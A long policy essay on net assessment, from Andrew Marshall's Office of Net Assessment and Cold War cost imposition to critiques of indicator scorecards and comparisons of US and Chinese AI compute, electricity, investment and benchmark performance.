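
If the Soviet economy was under strain, the United States could try to add to the strain. Cost imposition means choosing moves that lead a rival to spend more in response than the moves themselves cost, and American bombers are the standard example. A bomber that can fly low and arrive from many directions forces the defender to cover a very long border with radars, fighters and missiles. The Soviet Union kept a separate armed service for air defence, while the United States had largely given up defending itself against bombers. The argument is that by keeping and modernising its bombers, Washington drew Soviet money into defences that could not threaten American territory.

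The logic is reasonable, but the figures supporting it are weak. The clearest published ratio concerns the opposite problem, an American defence against Soviet attack. Noren cites Fred Kaplan's account of Pentagon studies that used CIA cost estimates. For every extra dollar the Soviets spent on attacking forces, the United States would have had to spend $3 to protect 70 percent of its industry, $2 to protect 60 percent, or $1 to protect 40 percent. These ratios covered civil defence and missile defence as well as defence against bombers. They suggest that defending against American attack was a bad bargain for Moscow, but Soviet labour was cheaper and Soviet geography was different, so the Soviet ratio could have been better or worse.

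On the Soviet side, the Konoplev report lists 11.1 billion rubles for maintaining air defence troops from 1976 to 1980, less than 4 percent of the 295.4 billion for maintaining all the armed forces. But the entry covers only air defence troops within the ground forces, and it excludes the purchase of their weapons. Even if the document is genuine, the figure can't show how much the Soviet Union spent on defending against bombers.

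A proper calculation would need two sums that are harder to find than a budget. One is the cost of American bombers beyond those the United States would have bought anyway for its own defence. The other is what the Soviets spent on air defence beyond what they would have spent without those extra bombers. Since estimates of total Soviet military spending still differ by a factor of two or more, any figure for the extra Soviet spending would be mostly guesswork.

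Even an exact figure for Soviet spending on air defence would not show whether American bombers caused it. Marshall's 1975 paper shows Soviet military activity growing steadily from at least 1964, while American spending fell from 1969 to 1973. Soviet growth slowed from about 1974 and was still slow in the middle of Reagan's build-up. Total Soviet spending therefore did not rise and fall with American spending. The bombers could still have changed what the Soviets bought within that total, which is all the cost-imposition argument requires. But Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to spend on air defence, and the air defence forces were a separate service with a budget to protect. Air defence expanded under Stalin, when bombers were America's main way of delivering atomic weapons, so that expansion fits either explanation.

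Marshall was not consistent on this point, as Michael Desch, a political scientist at Notre Dame and Marshall's main scholarly critic, complains in *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (The National Interest, 2014). In the 1950s and 1960s Marshall argued that internal processes drove most Soviet arms decisions, but in 1999 he wrote that "every action creates a reaction". Both views can be true if an organisation's own habits determine how it reacts to a rival. An assessor then has to show, for each case, which habit would lead the Soviets to respond to an American purchase with a larger one.

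There is better evidence that ONA meant to impose costs. In his 2002 foreword to Krepinevich's assessment, Marshall recalls that in the 1970s the Soviets seemed very worried about American "reconnaissance-strike complexes", systems that link sensors to accurate long-range weapons. ONA concluded that it would be useful to "intensify those concerns" by investing more in such systems. The foreword documents the intention, but Marshall wrote it more than twenty years later.

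The most ambitious version of the argument is that the arms race broke the Soviet economy. Harrison sets out a model in which American military spending, $x$, determines the minimum that the Soviets must spend to deter an attack, $y(x)$. They also need a minimum amount, $z$, for investment and for keeping the population loyal. With total output $Q$, the system is stable only while

$$y(x) + z \le Q$$

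If American spending grows faster than Soviet output, the left side eventually exceeds the right, and the Soviet position becomes unsustainable. Harrison finds the model attractive but doubts that it describes what happened. Such limits are rarely sharp. Germany, for example, tripled its war production between 1941 and 1944 under heavy bombing. When the limit did seem to bind the Soviet Union, in the late 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed it by accepting a smaller deterrent. The economy began to collapse in 1990 anyway. Cost imposition is therefore a plausible idea in the present debate over chip export controls, but it has no well-measured record of success.

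### Force ratios in Central Europe

NATO's governments spent decades asking whether they could stop a Warsaw Pact attack on West Germany. *Measuring the European Conventional Balance* (Posen, 1984) argued that NATO had to assess the balance carefully before it could choose sensibly among possible improvements. Posen and John Mearsheimer were among the "optimists", who thought that NATO's position was far from hopeless. Mearsheimer relied partly on a military rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point where it hopes to break through. The Pact's overall advantage was well below three to one.

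In 1988 Eliot Cohen, the former ONA assistant, attacked this work in the article *Toward Better Net Assessment*. Skypek cites the article as a warning that relying too heavily on the size and posture of forces leads to flawed assessments. Cohen also argued that military analysis is incomplete if it leaves out political decisions, such as when a government will order its army to mobilise.

Suppose NATO has 100 units spread evenly over ten sectors of the front, and the Pact has 185, close to the ratio in ONA's 1978 assessment. The Pact can put 30 units against NATO's 10 in each of two sectors, a three-to-one advantage, and still have 125 for the other eight, or more than 15 in each. The overall ratio therefore doesn't rule out a breakthrough. Mearsheimer answered this kind of objection by arguing that terrain limits how many units can fit into a sector and that NATO could move reserves to meet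 the attack. Whether the reserves would arrive in time depended on warning, on allied governments agreeing to act, and on how quickly commanders understood what they were seeing, all of which a count of forces handled badly.

The exchange continued into 1989, and Lynn-Jones and Miller's collection *Conventional Forces and American Defense Policy* (1989) includes contributors from both camps. The Cold War ended without the battle that would have tested either camp's expectations. Desch thinks the 1991 Gulf War, in which American ground forces won with surprising ease, fits the optimists' expectations better than Cohen's.

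That is a fair point about the likely winner, but Iraq was a poor stand-in for the Soviet army. The coalition also had months to assemble its forces, and NATO could not count on that much warning. The war gives little support to counting tanks as a way to compare armies, because training, air power and leadership did so much to make it one-sided. It suggests that the optimists may have been right about the outcome even though their method left out as much as Cohen said.

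Marshall may have been closer to the optimists than his former assistant was. According to Desch, Marshall sponsored interviews with Soviet émigrés that revealed ethnic divisions and demographic problems in the Red Army, and he became less pessimistic about the conventional balance as a result. If so, people trained in the same method disagreed about its best-known case, which is a reason to be careful about saying what "the method" found.

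### The 1992 assessment of a military revolution

ONA's assessment of a "military-technical revolution" is the closest precedent for a net assessment of AI, because it tried to judge what new technologies would mean before anyone had fully used them. In the foreword, Marshall traces the assessment to Soviet writing. His staff noticed in the mid to late 1970s that Soviet theorists expected a period of major change in warfare, based on technology the Americans were developing. The Soviets were thinking more about its consequences than the Americans were.

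In the mid-1980s Marshall and the economist Charles Wolf led a working group that looked twenty years ahead and chose a major change in warfare as one of three developments deserving special attention. In late 1990 or early 1991 Marshall asked Krepinevich to decide whether the Soviet theorists had been right. Krepinevich finished in July 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

Marshall says the result was "not typical" of ONA's assessments. It used very little classified information. One person or a small group usually produced an assessment, but this one drew on many panels, partly because Marshall wanted officials to share a vocabulary for discussing the subject. The panels compared the situation with the 1920s and 1930s, when armed forces had to work out how to use tanks, aircraft and aircraft carriers. They seemed to agree that a period of major change had begun, and that forces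 would get the full benefit of new equipment only if they also found new ways to fight and organise themselves.

The conclusion is sensible, but ONA had convened the panels to develop a shared language, so their agreement is weak evidence that the conclusion was true. In a May 1994 memorandum, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), Marshall called a revolution over the next 20 to 30 years still "a hypothesis or conjecture". He nevertheless wanted to act on it, if necessary by cutting the size of the forces, and even the readiness of some of them, to free money for experiments with new concepts and organisations. According to Desch, Marshall admitted in 1999 that analysts still had no framework or adequate models for judging the effects of information warfare.

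The 20 to 30 years have now passed, and Marshall's forecast looks broadly right, since accurate missiles, satellites and drones have changed how wars are fought. It's hard to judge the forecast more precisely because he never specified how large a change would count as a revolution. In his 2002 foreword, he expected the next wave of change to come from the biological and human sciences, but so far computing has mattered much more to armed forces.

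The 1992 study has a bigger limitation as a model, which is that it wasn't really a "net" assessment of two competing sides. Krepinevich started from a Soviet idea and examined whether it was correct, but there was no longer a Soviet rival whose forces and likely responses he could compare with those of the United States. The study is a useful model for judging how important a technology might become, but it gives much less guidance on which of two rivals will benefit.

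A rival may have benefited from the work. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2012) quotes Chen Zhou, a Chinese general and the main author of several of China's defence white papers, who said of Marshall's writing on the subject, "We translated every word he wrote." He might have been partly polite, but a public assessment informs both sides.

### The fact that RAND lacked

Bracken argues for net assessment by citing RAND's overestimate of Soviet bombers, which RAND made without knowing the secret facts about their engines. The error can also be a warning about the method, because even a well-organised comparison is wrong if one important input is wrong, and the analyst may have no way of noticing.

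Access to secrets does not fully solve the problem either. According to Desch, Marshall obtained sensitive intelligence on the Soviet nuclear arsenal in the late 1950s and early 1960s that was unavailable to other RAND analysts. Desch argues that this intelligence should have shown Marshall that the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, did not exist. Marshall was a consultant to the Gaither Committee, an official panel that helped spread the alarm, but he apparently failed to change its members' minds. He also did some work for John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign, which made the gap an issue. The episode suggests that an analyst can have the correct information without it affecting the assessment that officials read. It doesn't prove bad faith, because Desch is inferring what Marshall must have known.

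### Who tells the story

Most of ONA's record remains secret. In 2014, Desch counted roughly 25 net assessments over four decades. By then the government had declassified one, the 1992 study that Marshall called untypical. Skypek writes that the published literature on the method consists of a few articles, mostly by former practitioners.

The fullest account of the office's successes, *The Last Warrior* (2015), is by Krepinevich and Watts, who both worked for Marshall. They think his pursuit of an accurate figure for the Soviet defence burden was perhaps his most important contribution in the last decade of the Cold War. Both were also at CSBA, a research institute that by Desch's account received almost $3 million a year from ONA, about 40 percent of the institute's budget. Schutte describes a small and intensely loyal circle of former colleagues, known as "St. Andrew's Prep", who protect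 Marshall's reputation. Schutte himself relied on long interviews with Marshall and his associates, but he treated the interviews as subjective testimony and preferred documents where he had them.

The accounts may still be true. Former staff know things that outsiders don't, and Watts in particular has worked for years to get documents declassified. But former staff choose which episodes to tell, and a reader can't compare the successes with the assessments that were wrong or that nobody used.

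Influence is especially hard to trace. Desch searched the memoirs of the defence secretaries Marshall served and found only two references to him, a brief one by Harold Brown and a warm one by Donald Rumsfeld. Krepinevich and Watts concede that Marshall did little to overcome other officials' mistrust and could not make policymakers act on what he gave them. Marshall was proudest of the network of scholars he had developed. The Nation's *The Man From ONA* attributes the twelve-person office's influence partly to former staff who went on to industry, universities and military research institutes. Ideas spread through such contacts leave few records, and the office's supporters can easily credit it with decisions that officials would have made anyway.

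Desch also argues that Marshall pushed his insights to hawkish extremes, and that his preoccupation with China and the military revolution led him to ignore terrorism before September 2001. He asks why Marshall felt such urgency about a long competition if he knew the Soviet economy was in deep trouble. These are good objections, but Desch's case is weak on the defence burden. He writes that Marshall consistently thought the Soviets used their strategic resources more efficiently than the Americans did. But in the 1975 paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Marshall argued that official analysts had overestimated the efficiency of Soviet military production, and this was his main reason for raising the estimate of the burden.

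Marshall's defenders say critics are wrong to judge him as a forecaster. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Andy Marshall's Century* (2019) says he thought it dangerous to base national security on predictions. In his defenders' view, a good assessment prepares officials for several possible futures and improves the questions they ask. This defense has some merit, but two of Marshall's own four questions were how big a problem was and whether it was getting worse. Answers to those questions can be wrong, and an office that accepts credit for foresight must also answer for what it failed to foresee.

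Marshall's defenders credit him with foresight, above all about China. CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), which argues against closing ONA, says that in the 1990s the office saw China's intention to challenge the American-led order when few others in Washington were paying attention, and did so on a research budget of about $20 million. Desch answers that plenty of strategists reached the same conclusion independently. The 1994 memorandum is better evidence than either recollection because it was written at the time. In it, Marshall complained that the Pentagon was neglecting "really major competitors 20 to 30 years from now". The passage doesn't name China, but the warning was right, and it went against planning guidance that concentrated on two near-term wars with medium-sized opponents.

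### How strong the evidence is

There is fairly good evidence that net assessment leads analysts to useful questions. The defence burden is the strongest case, because Marshall's reasoning survives in a document written before the CIA's revision, and later evidence supports much of it. There is only weak evidence that the method gives more accurate answers than its competitors. Nobody has compared ONA's judgements over forty years with those of the CIA, academic researchers or the armed services on the same questions, and outsiders can't do so while almost all the assessments are secret. The few public cases are also the ones ONA's supporters and critics found most worth arguing about, so they probably aren't representative.

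The systematic review of the classified record that Desch proposes would help, and ONA's defenders have as much reason to want it as he does. Until someone does it, readers should judge an assessment by evidence and reasoning that others can check, and give very little weight to the name of the method. This matters for China as it did for the Soviet Union. Marshall and Shulsky (2018), in *Assessing Sustainability of Command Economies and Totalitarian Regimes*, expected the United States to face more rivals with opaque economies, and the Soviet case shows that even basic figures for such a country can remain in dispute long after the rivalry ends.

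## How indicator scorecards work and what they leave out

Most public comparisons of American and Chinese AI are scorecards, which rate countries on several indicators and often combine the ratings into one weighted score. Readers can check a scorecard far more easily than a secret assessment, because its makers usually publish the formula and name their data sources. The arithmetic is simple, and working through it shows where the score depends on judgement.

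### Building a score

The maker first chooses indicators, such as the number of AI chips in a country or the share of its firms that use AI. These have different units, so the next step is to put them on a common scale. If a country's value on an indicator is $x$, and min and max are the lowest and highest values among all the countries, its rescaled value is

$$z = \frac{x - \min}{\max - \min}$$

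The lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The maker then gives each indicator a weight $w$, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes the total

$$S = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The figures below are invented to illustrate the method. Neither country scores 1.0 on adoption because some third country leads there.

| Indicator | United States | China | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
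| Compute | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Electricity | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Adoption | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With weights A, the American score is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.76, and the Chinese score is 0.59. With weights B, the United States gets 0.60 and China gets 0.78. The ranking has reversed, although nothing about either country has changed. With these figures, the United States comes out ahead only if

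$$0.7\,w_{\text{compute}} > 0.6\,w_{\text{electricity}} + 0.2\,w_{\text{adoption}}$$

The United States leads only if compute gets more than about 36 percent of the total weight, with the rest split equally between electricity and adoption. Weighting all three equally, which may seem neutral, puts China ahead by 0.70 to 0.67.

Rescaling can also mislead. If the lowest country has no chips and the United States doubles its stock, China's compute score falls from 0.3 to 0.15, even though China has as many chips as before. A country's score can therefore drop even when its own stock is growing quickly.

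Adding the indicators together causes a different problem, because spare electricity then makes up for missing chips in the total, even though a data centre needs both. On those two indicators alone, weighted equally, China scores 0.65. If its electricity score were 0.5 instead of 1.0, its total would be 0.40. The extra electricity adds 0.25 points even if China has no chips to run on it.

One alternative is to take the lower of the two values. The United States then gets 0.4, its electricity score, so more American chips wouldn't raise its result. China gets 0.3 whether its electricity score is 0.5 or 1.0.

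This rule is too strict if taken literally. An electricity score of 0.3 may not match the power that chips scoring 0.3 would use, so a real calculation would compare the power the chips draw with the power available to them. Plentiful electricity can also make up for some of a chip shortage, since a country can run older chips that use more power for the same work. Since 2010, the United Nations' Human Development Index has used a compromise, the geometric mean, in which a low score on one component lowers the overall score more than it would in a sum. For chips and electricity, the geometric mean would give the United States 0.63 and China 0.55.

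### How the current scorecards rate the two countries

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes one of the best-known scorecards. In *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) describe an edition that covered 36 countries with 42 indicators grouped into eight "pillars". They rescaled each indicator from 0 to 100, took a weighted average of the indicators within each pillar, and then took a weighted average of the pillars. Four senior members of the team proposed weights separately, and the tool uses the median. The team thought education and responsible AI were relatively important but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries poorly, so a low weight doesn't necessarily mean that a pillar matters little.

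Based on 2023 data, the United States scored 70.06 and China 40.17. The two countries differed much more on individual components than in their total scores. Private AI investment was \$67.22 billion in the United States and \$7.76 billion in China. The United States produced 61 notable machine-learning models and China produced 15, but China granted nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States.

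On the tool's sub-index for economic competitiveness, the United States scored 59.27, China 27.09 and Luxembourg 26.25. Luxembourg did so well because several of the indicators are rates, such as the concentration of AI talent in the workforce, and a small rich country can score highly on these. The sub-index adds these rates to totals such as investment, so it is hard to say what the resulting number measures. The scores are not good evidence that Luxembourg nearly matches China as an economic competitor in AI.

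The latest edition, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), appeared in November 2025. It extended the data to 2024 and cut the number of indicators, to 23 in seven pillars according to AI Spectrum India. The United States scored 78.6 and China 36.95, according to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China*. The gap between them had apparently grown from about 30 points to almost 42, but the change of indicators makes the two editions hard to compare. India, for instance, rose from fourth place to third while its score fell from 25.54 to 21.59. Stanford HAI promised another update by the end of 2026 in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

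A Chinese scorecard also ranks the United States ahead of China, but its trend is the opposite of Stanford's. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body, compiles it with Peking University and rates 46 countries on 41 indicators. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, gives the latest scores as 78.44 for the United States and 60.49 for China. The gap was 22.02 points in 2023, 19.96 in 2024 and 17.95 in 2025, whereas Stanford's scores show the American lead growing between 2023 and 2024. The American scores in the two latest editions are almost identical, so nearly all the disagreement is about China. Without the full list of Chinese weights, an outsider can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of indicators and how much from the weighting.

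*Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), a broader scorecard from Harvard's Belfer Center, rates 25 countries in five technologies. Semiconductors count for 35 percent of the total score, AI for 25, biotechnology for 20, space for 15 and quantum technology for 5. The AI score combines eight pillars, using the same kind of rescaling and addition as the worked example.

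| Pillar | Weight | What the index counts |
|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | 20% | Private funding for AI |
| Human capital | 20% | AI publications |
| Algorithms | 15% | Notable machine-learning models |
| Computing power | 15% | Ranked supercomputers |
| Data | 15% | Internet users, and broadband per person |
| Accuracy of top models | 10% | Share of head-to-head test comparisons won |
| Global player | 2.5% | Part in AI summits, safety commitments and other initiatives |
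| Regulatory | 2.5% | AI-related laws passed, 2016–2023 |

Rosenbach and colleagues conclude that the United States has a considerable lead, with China and Europe roughly tied behind it. They put the United States first in funding, computing power and algorithms, and China first in data and human capital.

The right-hand column of the table makes these results look less solid. China's lead in "data" is largely a lead in internet users, but a developer in either country can train a model on text from the open web, wherever its writers live. "Human capital" is a count of papers. For computing power, the index counts machines on the TOP500, a list of supercomputers whose owners choose to submit test results, so it can miss company data centres. The Federal Reserve (2025) used a source that tracks AI supercomputers specifically, and put the American share of capacity at about 74 percent and the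 Chinese share at 14 percent. That source covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total.

Another weakness of the index, published in June 2025, is that it relies mostly on data from 2023. Rosenbach and colleagues write that DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, both released in 2025, showed that the American lead may be more vulnerable than people had assumed. That may well be the most important judgement in their AI chapter, but most of the data behind the scores are too old to reflect it.

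The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, avoids weighting problems by measuring only research. For each technology, ASPI finds the most-cited 10 percent of papers from each year and divides the credit for each paper among its authors and their institutions. Each author of a five-author paper gets 20 percent of the credit, and if an author lists two institutions, each institution gets 10 percent. ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. The risk is rated high only if the leading country has at least three times the output of the next country and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. If the leading country has 3.5 times the output of the next but only four of the top ten institutions, the risk is rated low.

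China is far ahead by this measure. According to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, which presents the 2026 update on ASPI's own commentary site, The Strategist, China led in 69 of 74 technologies in 2021–2025, up from 66 in the previous five-year period. The number of technologies with a high monopoly risk rose from 33 to 41. In the AI category, that number doubled to four, which now include machine learning. China also overtook the United States in research on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots.

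ASPI's result doesn't contradict Stanford's. According to the article in The Strategist, the tracker measures the intensity of a country's research effort, which ASPI regards as a sign of its future technological level, not its current one. The article later calls China's leads "monopolistic" and suggests that other countries should now worry about dependence in those fields. Those claims are less careful, because published research is open to everyone, including competitors, and companies can keep their most valuable methods secret. A large share of the best-cited papers is good evidence of a strong research base, but to show that a monopoly will follow, ASPI would need to find out how often such leads have turned into control of an industry.

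### RAND's scorecard of military operations

RAND's *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* (Heginbotham, Nixon and colleagues, 2015) compares the American and Chinese armed forces by using models to estimate how well each could carry out particular operations, rather than by adding up their ships and aircraft.

RAND's 2015 report "The U.S.-China Military Scorecard" assessed two possible conflicts, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and a fight over the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. It compared the two sides in 1996, 2003, 2010 and 2017; the 2017 assessment was a forecast. Nine of its ten scorecards covered conventional operations, including Chinese missile attacks on American air bases, the contest for control of the air, and attacks on ships. The tenth covered nuclear forces. The conventional scorecards used a five-step scale, from a major American advantage to a major Chinese one. A side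 had an advantage if it could achieve its main aims in a useful amount of time and the other side would have trouble doing so.

RAND's *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* modelled how the loss of air bases would affect an air battle, which a count of each country's fighter aircraft would leave out. It estimated that a fairly small number of accurate missiles could close Kadena, the American base on Okinawa, for several crucial days at the start of a war. For a war over Taiwan in 2017, it projected that American commanders probably couldn't find enough bases for the aircraft they would need to win within seven days. The United States could still win a longer campaign, but its ships and ground forces would be exposed to Chinese air attack in the meantime.

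The American position depended heavily on distance from China. It was generally better around the Spratlys than around Taiwan, and it was getting worse in both places. Heginbotham and colleagues could therefore say that China remained well behind overall but was becoming a serious opponent close to its own coast. They didn't combine their ten ratings into a single score, which would have hidden this contrast.

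The study is about halfway between a scorecard and a net assessment. It includes scenarios, a long trend, and the effects of both sides' forces on each other in battle, but it covers much less of how each government would change its purchases over the years in response to the other. A similar study of AI would also be hard to do. Analysts know roughly how many missiles it takes to crater a runway, but nobody has an equally well-tested way to estimate what a country gains in a crisis from, for example, having a better AI model than its rival.

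### What scorecards are good for

A scorecard takes few resources to build compared with other work in this field. Rosenbach and colleagues, a team of mostly students, recent graduates and research assistants, gathered more than 3,375 data points from public and commercial sources. Others can repeat the exercise, and readers can change the weights in the Stanford and Belfer indexes online to see how the rankings change. ONA also used weighted scores, so practitioners of net assessment did not object to them in principle.

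Scorecards help a net assessor most by providing a long series of comparable figures, and ASPI's tracker provides an especially good one. Information Age reports that China led in 3 of 64 technologies in 2003–2007 and in 57 of them by the tracker's 2024 update. Like the build-up of missiles facing Taiwan, this change is easy to miss from one year to the next, but any account of the two countries' scientific strength would have to explain it.

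Analysts can also check each country's scorecards against the other's. A Chinese state institute has some reason to make China look good, but its index still puts the United States well ahead. 刘 quotes Li Xiuquan, a director at the institute, who says that China has less computing capacity and fewer highly cited papers at top AI conferences than the United States, and that the gap in AI venture investment has widened. American sources alone would be less likely to persuade a sceptical reader of this.

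For most purposes, the assessor should use the original figures rather than the combined score. Investment in dollars can be compared between 2023 and 2024 if the source counted it the same way in both years. A combined score out of 100 also depends on the leading country's growth that year, the weights, and any indicators that the scorecard's makers added or dropped.

### What the total can't show

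Changing the weights doesn't account for complementarity, the way one resource may be useless without another, because the formula still adds the scores together. Rosenbach and colleagues write that limited computing power is holding India and Brazil back from using their strengths in people and data, but their formula gives India full credit for those strengths however little computing power it has. Their written judgement is better than the score.

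A total also leaves out each country's purpose, which matters in the worked example as it did in Marshall's comments on the two navies. Weights A might suit a country that wants to train the most capable models, while weights B might suit one that wants AI in every factory. Choosing weights means deciding what the competition is for, so applying one set to both countries assumes that they want the same thing. Rosenbach and colleagues also chose their indicators so that "more" always means "better", so their index gives a country credit for every AI law it passes, whether the law funds research or restricts it.

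Scorecards leave out organisation for the more practical reason that it's hard to count. Rosenbach and colleagues attribute the American lead mainly to a decentralised system in which companies, universities and government bodies can pool expertise quickly, but none of their eight AI pillars measures this. Fattorini and colleagues wanted to include the share of businesses that use AI, which would have given some indication of how well a country puts its technology to work, but the surveys covered too few countries. As a result, a scorecard could miss an organisational advantage like the one that helped Germany defeat France in 1940.

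Finally, a scorecard doesn't show how countries react to each other. Each country has its own row of figures, and one row affects another only through the rescaling. When American export controls keep chips out of China, a good measure of compute will correctly show a wider American lead. But the controls may also lead Chinese companies and officials to spend more on making chips at home. If that works, China's semiconductor figure will rise some years later, and the table won't link the rise to the American controls.

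## How the American and Chinese AI efforts differ

The United States has far more AI computing power than China, more private investment in its developers, and the most capable models. China has more electricity, trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, and publishes the best open-weight models. Each difference helps a country only under certain conditions, and it may help the one that seems to be behind.

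### Chips and computing power

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States has obtained 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the compute, which implies that the average chip in China does about half as much work as the average chip elsewhere. Chinese buyers rely on weaker chips partly because of American export controls.

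Epoch worked mainly from customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, one of the last steps in making them. This method should work well for Nvidia's chips but less well for chips that Chinese companies make and package at home. Customs records may also miss smuggled chips, and they don't show who rents time in a data centre. China's true share could therefore be above 10 percent, but Epoch's estimate would have to be badly wrong for China to be ahead.

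A Chinese estimate is more favorable to China but still has the United States ahead. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, quoted in Li (2026), *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, puts China at 21 percent of the world's computing capacity and the United States at 46 percent. Wu seems to be counting all kinds of computing, which would include many machines that do little AI work.

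The American lead is growing, and whether it keeps growing depends partly on Chinese factories. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House of Representatives committee in April that Chinese manufacturers aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a year to 100,000 within one or two years (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. But these companies can't buy the best chipmaking machines, and the older ones waste more of each wafer. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's.

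Having more compute helps the United States most in training very large models or running many copies of them. It helps much less with jobs that small models already do well, such as spotting faulty parts on an assembly line.

### Electricity

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has been adding generating capacity much faster. *USA vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a July scorecard on a trading-news site, also puts China ahead on power. Its ratings deserve little weight, though, because they show the United States leading in chips only "by a whisker", which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures.

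National electricity totals are a poor guide to how much AI each country could run, because a data centre needs power at its own site, through a grid connection that can take years to build. The largest American data centres now draw around a gigawatt, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Spare power at suitable sites would be a better measure, but comparable figures for the two countries are scarce.

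Chips and power also limit each other. Suppose a country has $N$ chips, each of which does $c$ units of work and draws $w$ kilowatts, and its data centres have $P$ kilowatts available. The compute it can actually use is

$$C = c \times \min\left(N, \frac{P}{w}\right)$$

Two hypothetical countries, Blue and Red, both use chips that draw one kilowatt each. Blue has 1 million chips that each do one unit of work, but only 800 megawatts to run them, so it gets 800,000 units and leaves 200,000 chips idle. Red has 2,000 megawatts but only 300,000 chips that each do half a unit, so it gets 150,000 units and leaves most of its power unused.

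Another 200 megawatts would give Blue 200,000 more units but wouldn't help Red, which would instead gain 100,000 units from another 200,000 chips. The same number of chips would add nothing for Blue. Red has enough power to run more than 1.6 million of its weaker chips, and would overtake Blue if it had that many. Its electricity would then become an advantage, since Blue could respond only by finding more power or more efficient chips.

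China probably resembles Red, since Chan considers advanced chip manufacturing its main near-term bottleneck. But China's abundant power already helps somewhat. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them into systems such as the CloudMatrix 384, which needs more electricity than a comparable American system to do the same work.

### Private and state money

Most American AI funding comes from companies and investors. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts American private investment in AI at more than \$109 billion in 2024, compared with about \$3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford's latest AI Index, gives a newer private total of \$285.9 billion. Stanford's figure for 2023 was \$67 billion, so private investment has roughly quadrupled in about two years.

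The spending plans of the largest companies show a similar imbalance. Alibaba plans to invest more than \$53 billion in AI over three years, or about \$18 billion a year. According to Chan, Microsoft spent about \$80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend \$650 billion in 2026. By October, the same four companies' plans, as reported by Fortune, totaled as much as \$740 billion, though some of that is not for AI.

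Figures for private investment leave out most of what the Chinese state spends. For example, Beijing has a new national venture capital fund of \$138 billion, with robotics among its priorities. The private figures therefore overstate the American lead, but it's hard to know by how much, because state funds often announce a funding target long before they spend the money. Even if the fund spent everything on AI in one year, that would be only about a fifth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

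Chinese developers are also starting to raise money on the stock market. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Z.ai, a Beijing developer, went public in Hong Kong in January at a value of \$7 billion and was worth about \$65 billion by mid-July. That was about 600 times its 2025 revenue of \$105 million.

The American lead in capital helps as long as investors expect a return. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on technical ability, because developers need revenue to attract more investment. If AI revenue disappointed, American companies would probably have to cut back sharply. A government can keep funding a programme that loses money, so a slump might narrow the gap between the two countries even if it hurt both.

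### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models behind the best American ones by as little as about 3 percent or as much as about eight months. The percentages compare scores on benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks, at a single date. The time lag is how long ago the best American models reached the Chinese models' current scores.

In percentage terms, the gap between American and Chinese AI looks small and has been shrinking. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's research arm put the Chinese shortfall at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Caixin Global cites 2.7 percent from Stanford's index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent in October.

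These percentages depend heavily on how hard the tests are. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, compared the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (CAISI 2026). On problems from a school mathematics contest, DeepSeek scored 96 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 99 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

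CAISI allows for difficulty by using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the model's chance of solving the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, using a scale on which 400 points of ability mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. The formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93 percent chance on a task DeepSeek solves half the time, and a 99.6 percent chance on one DeepSeek solves 95 percent of the time. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 43 percentage points on a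 hard test but less than 5 on an easy one.

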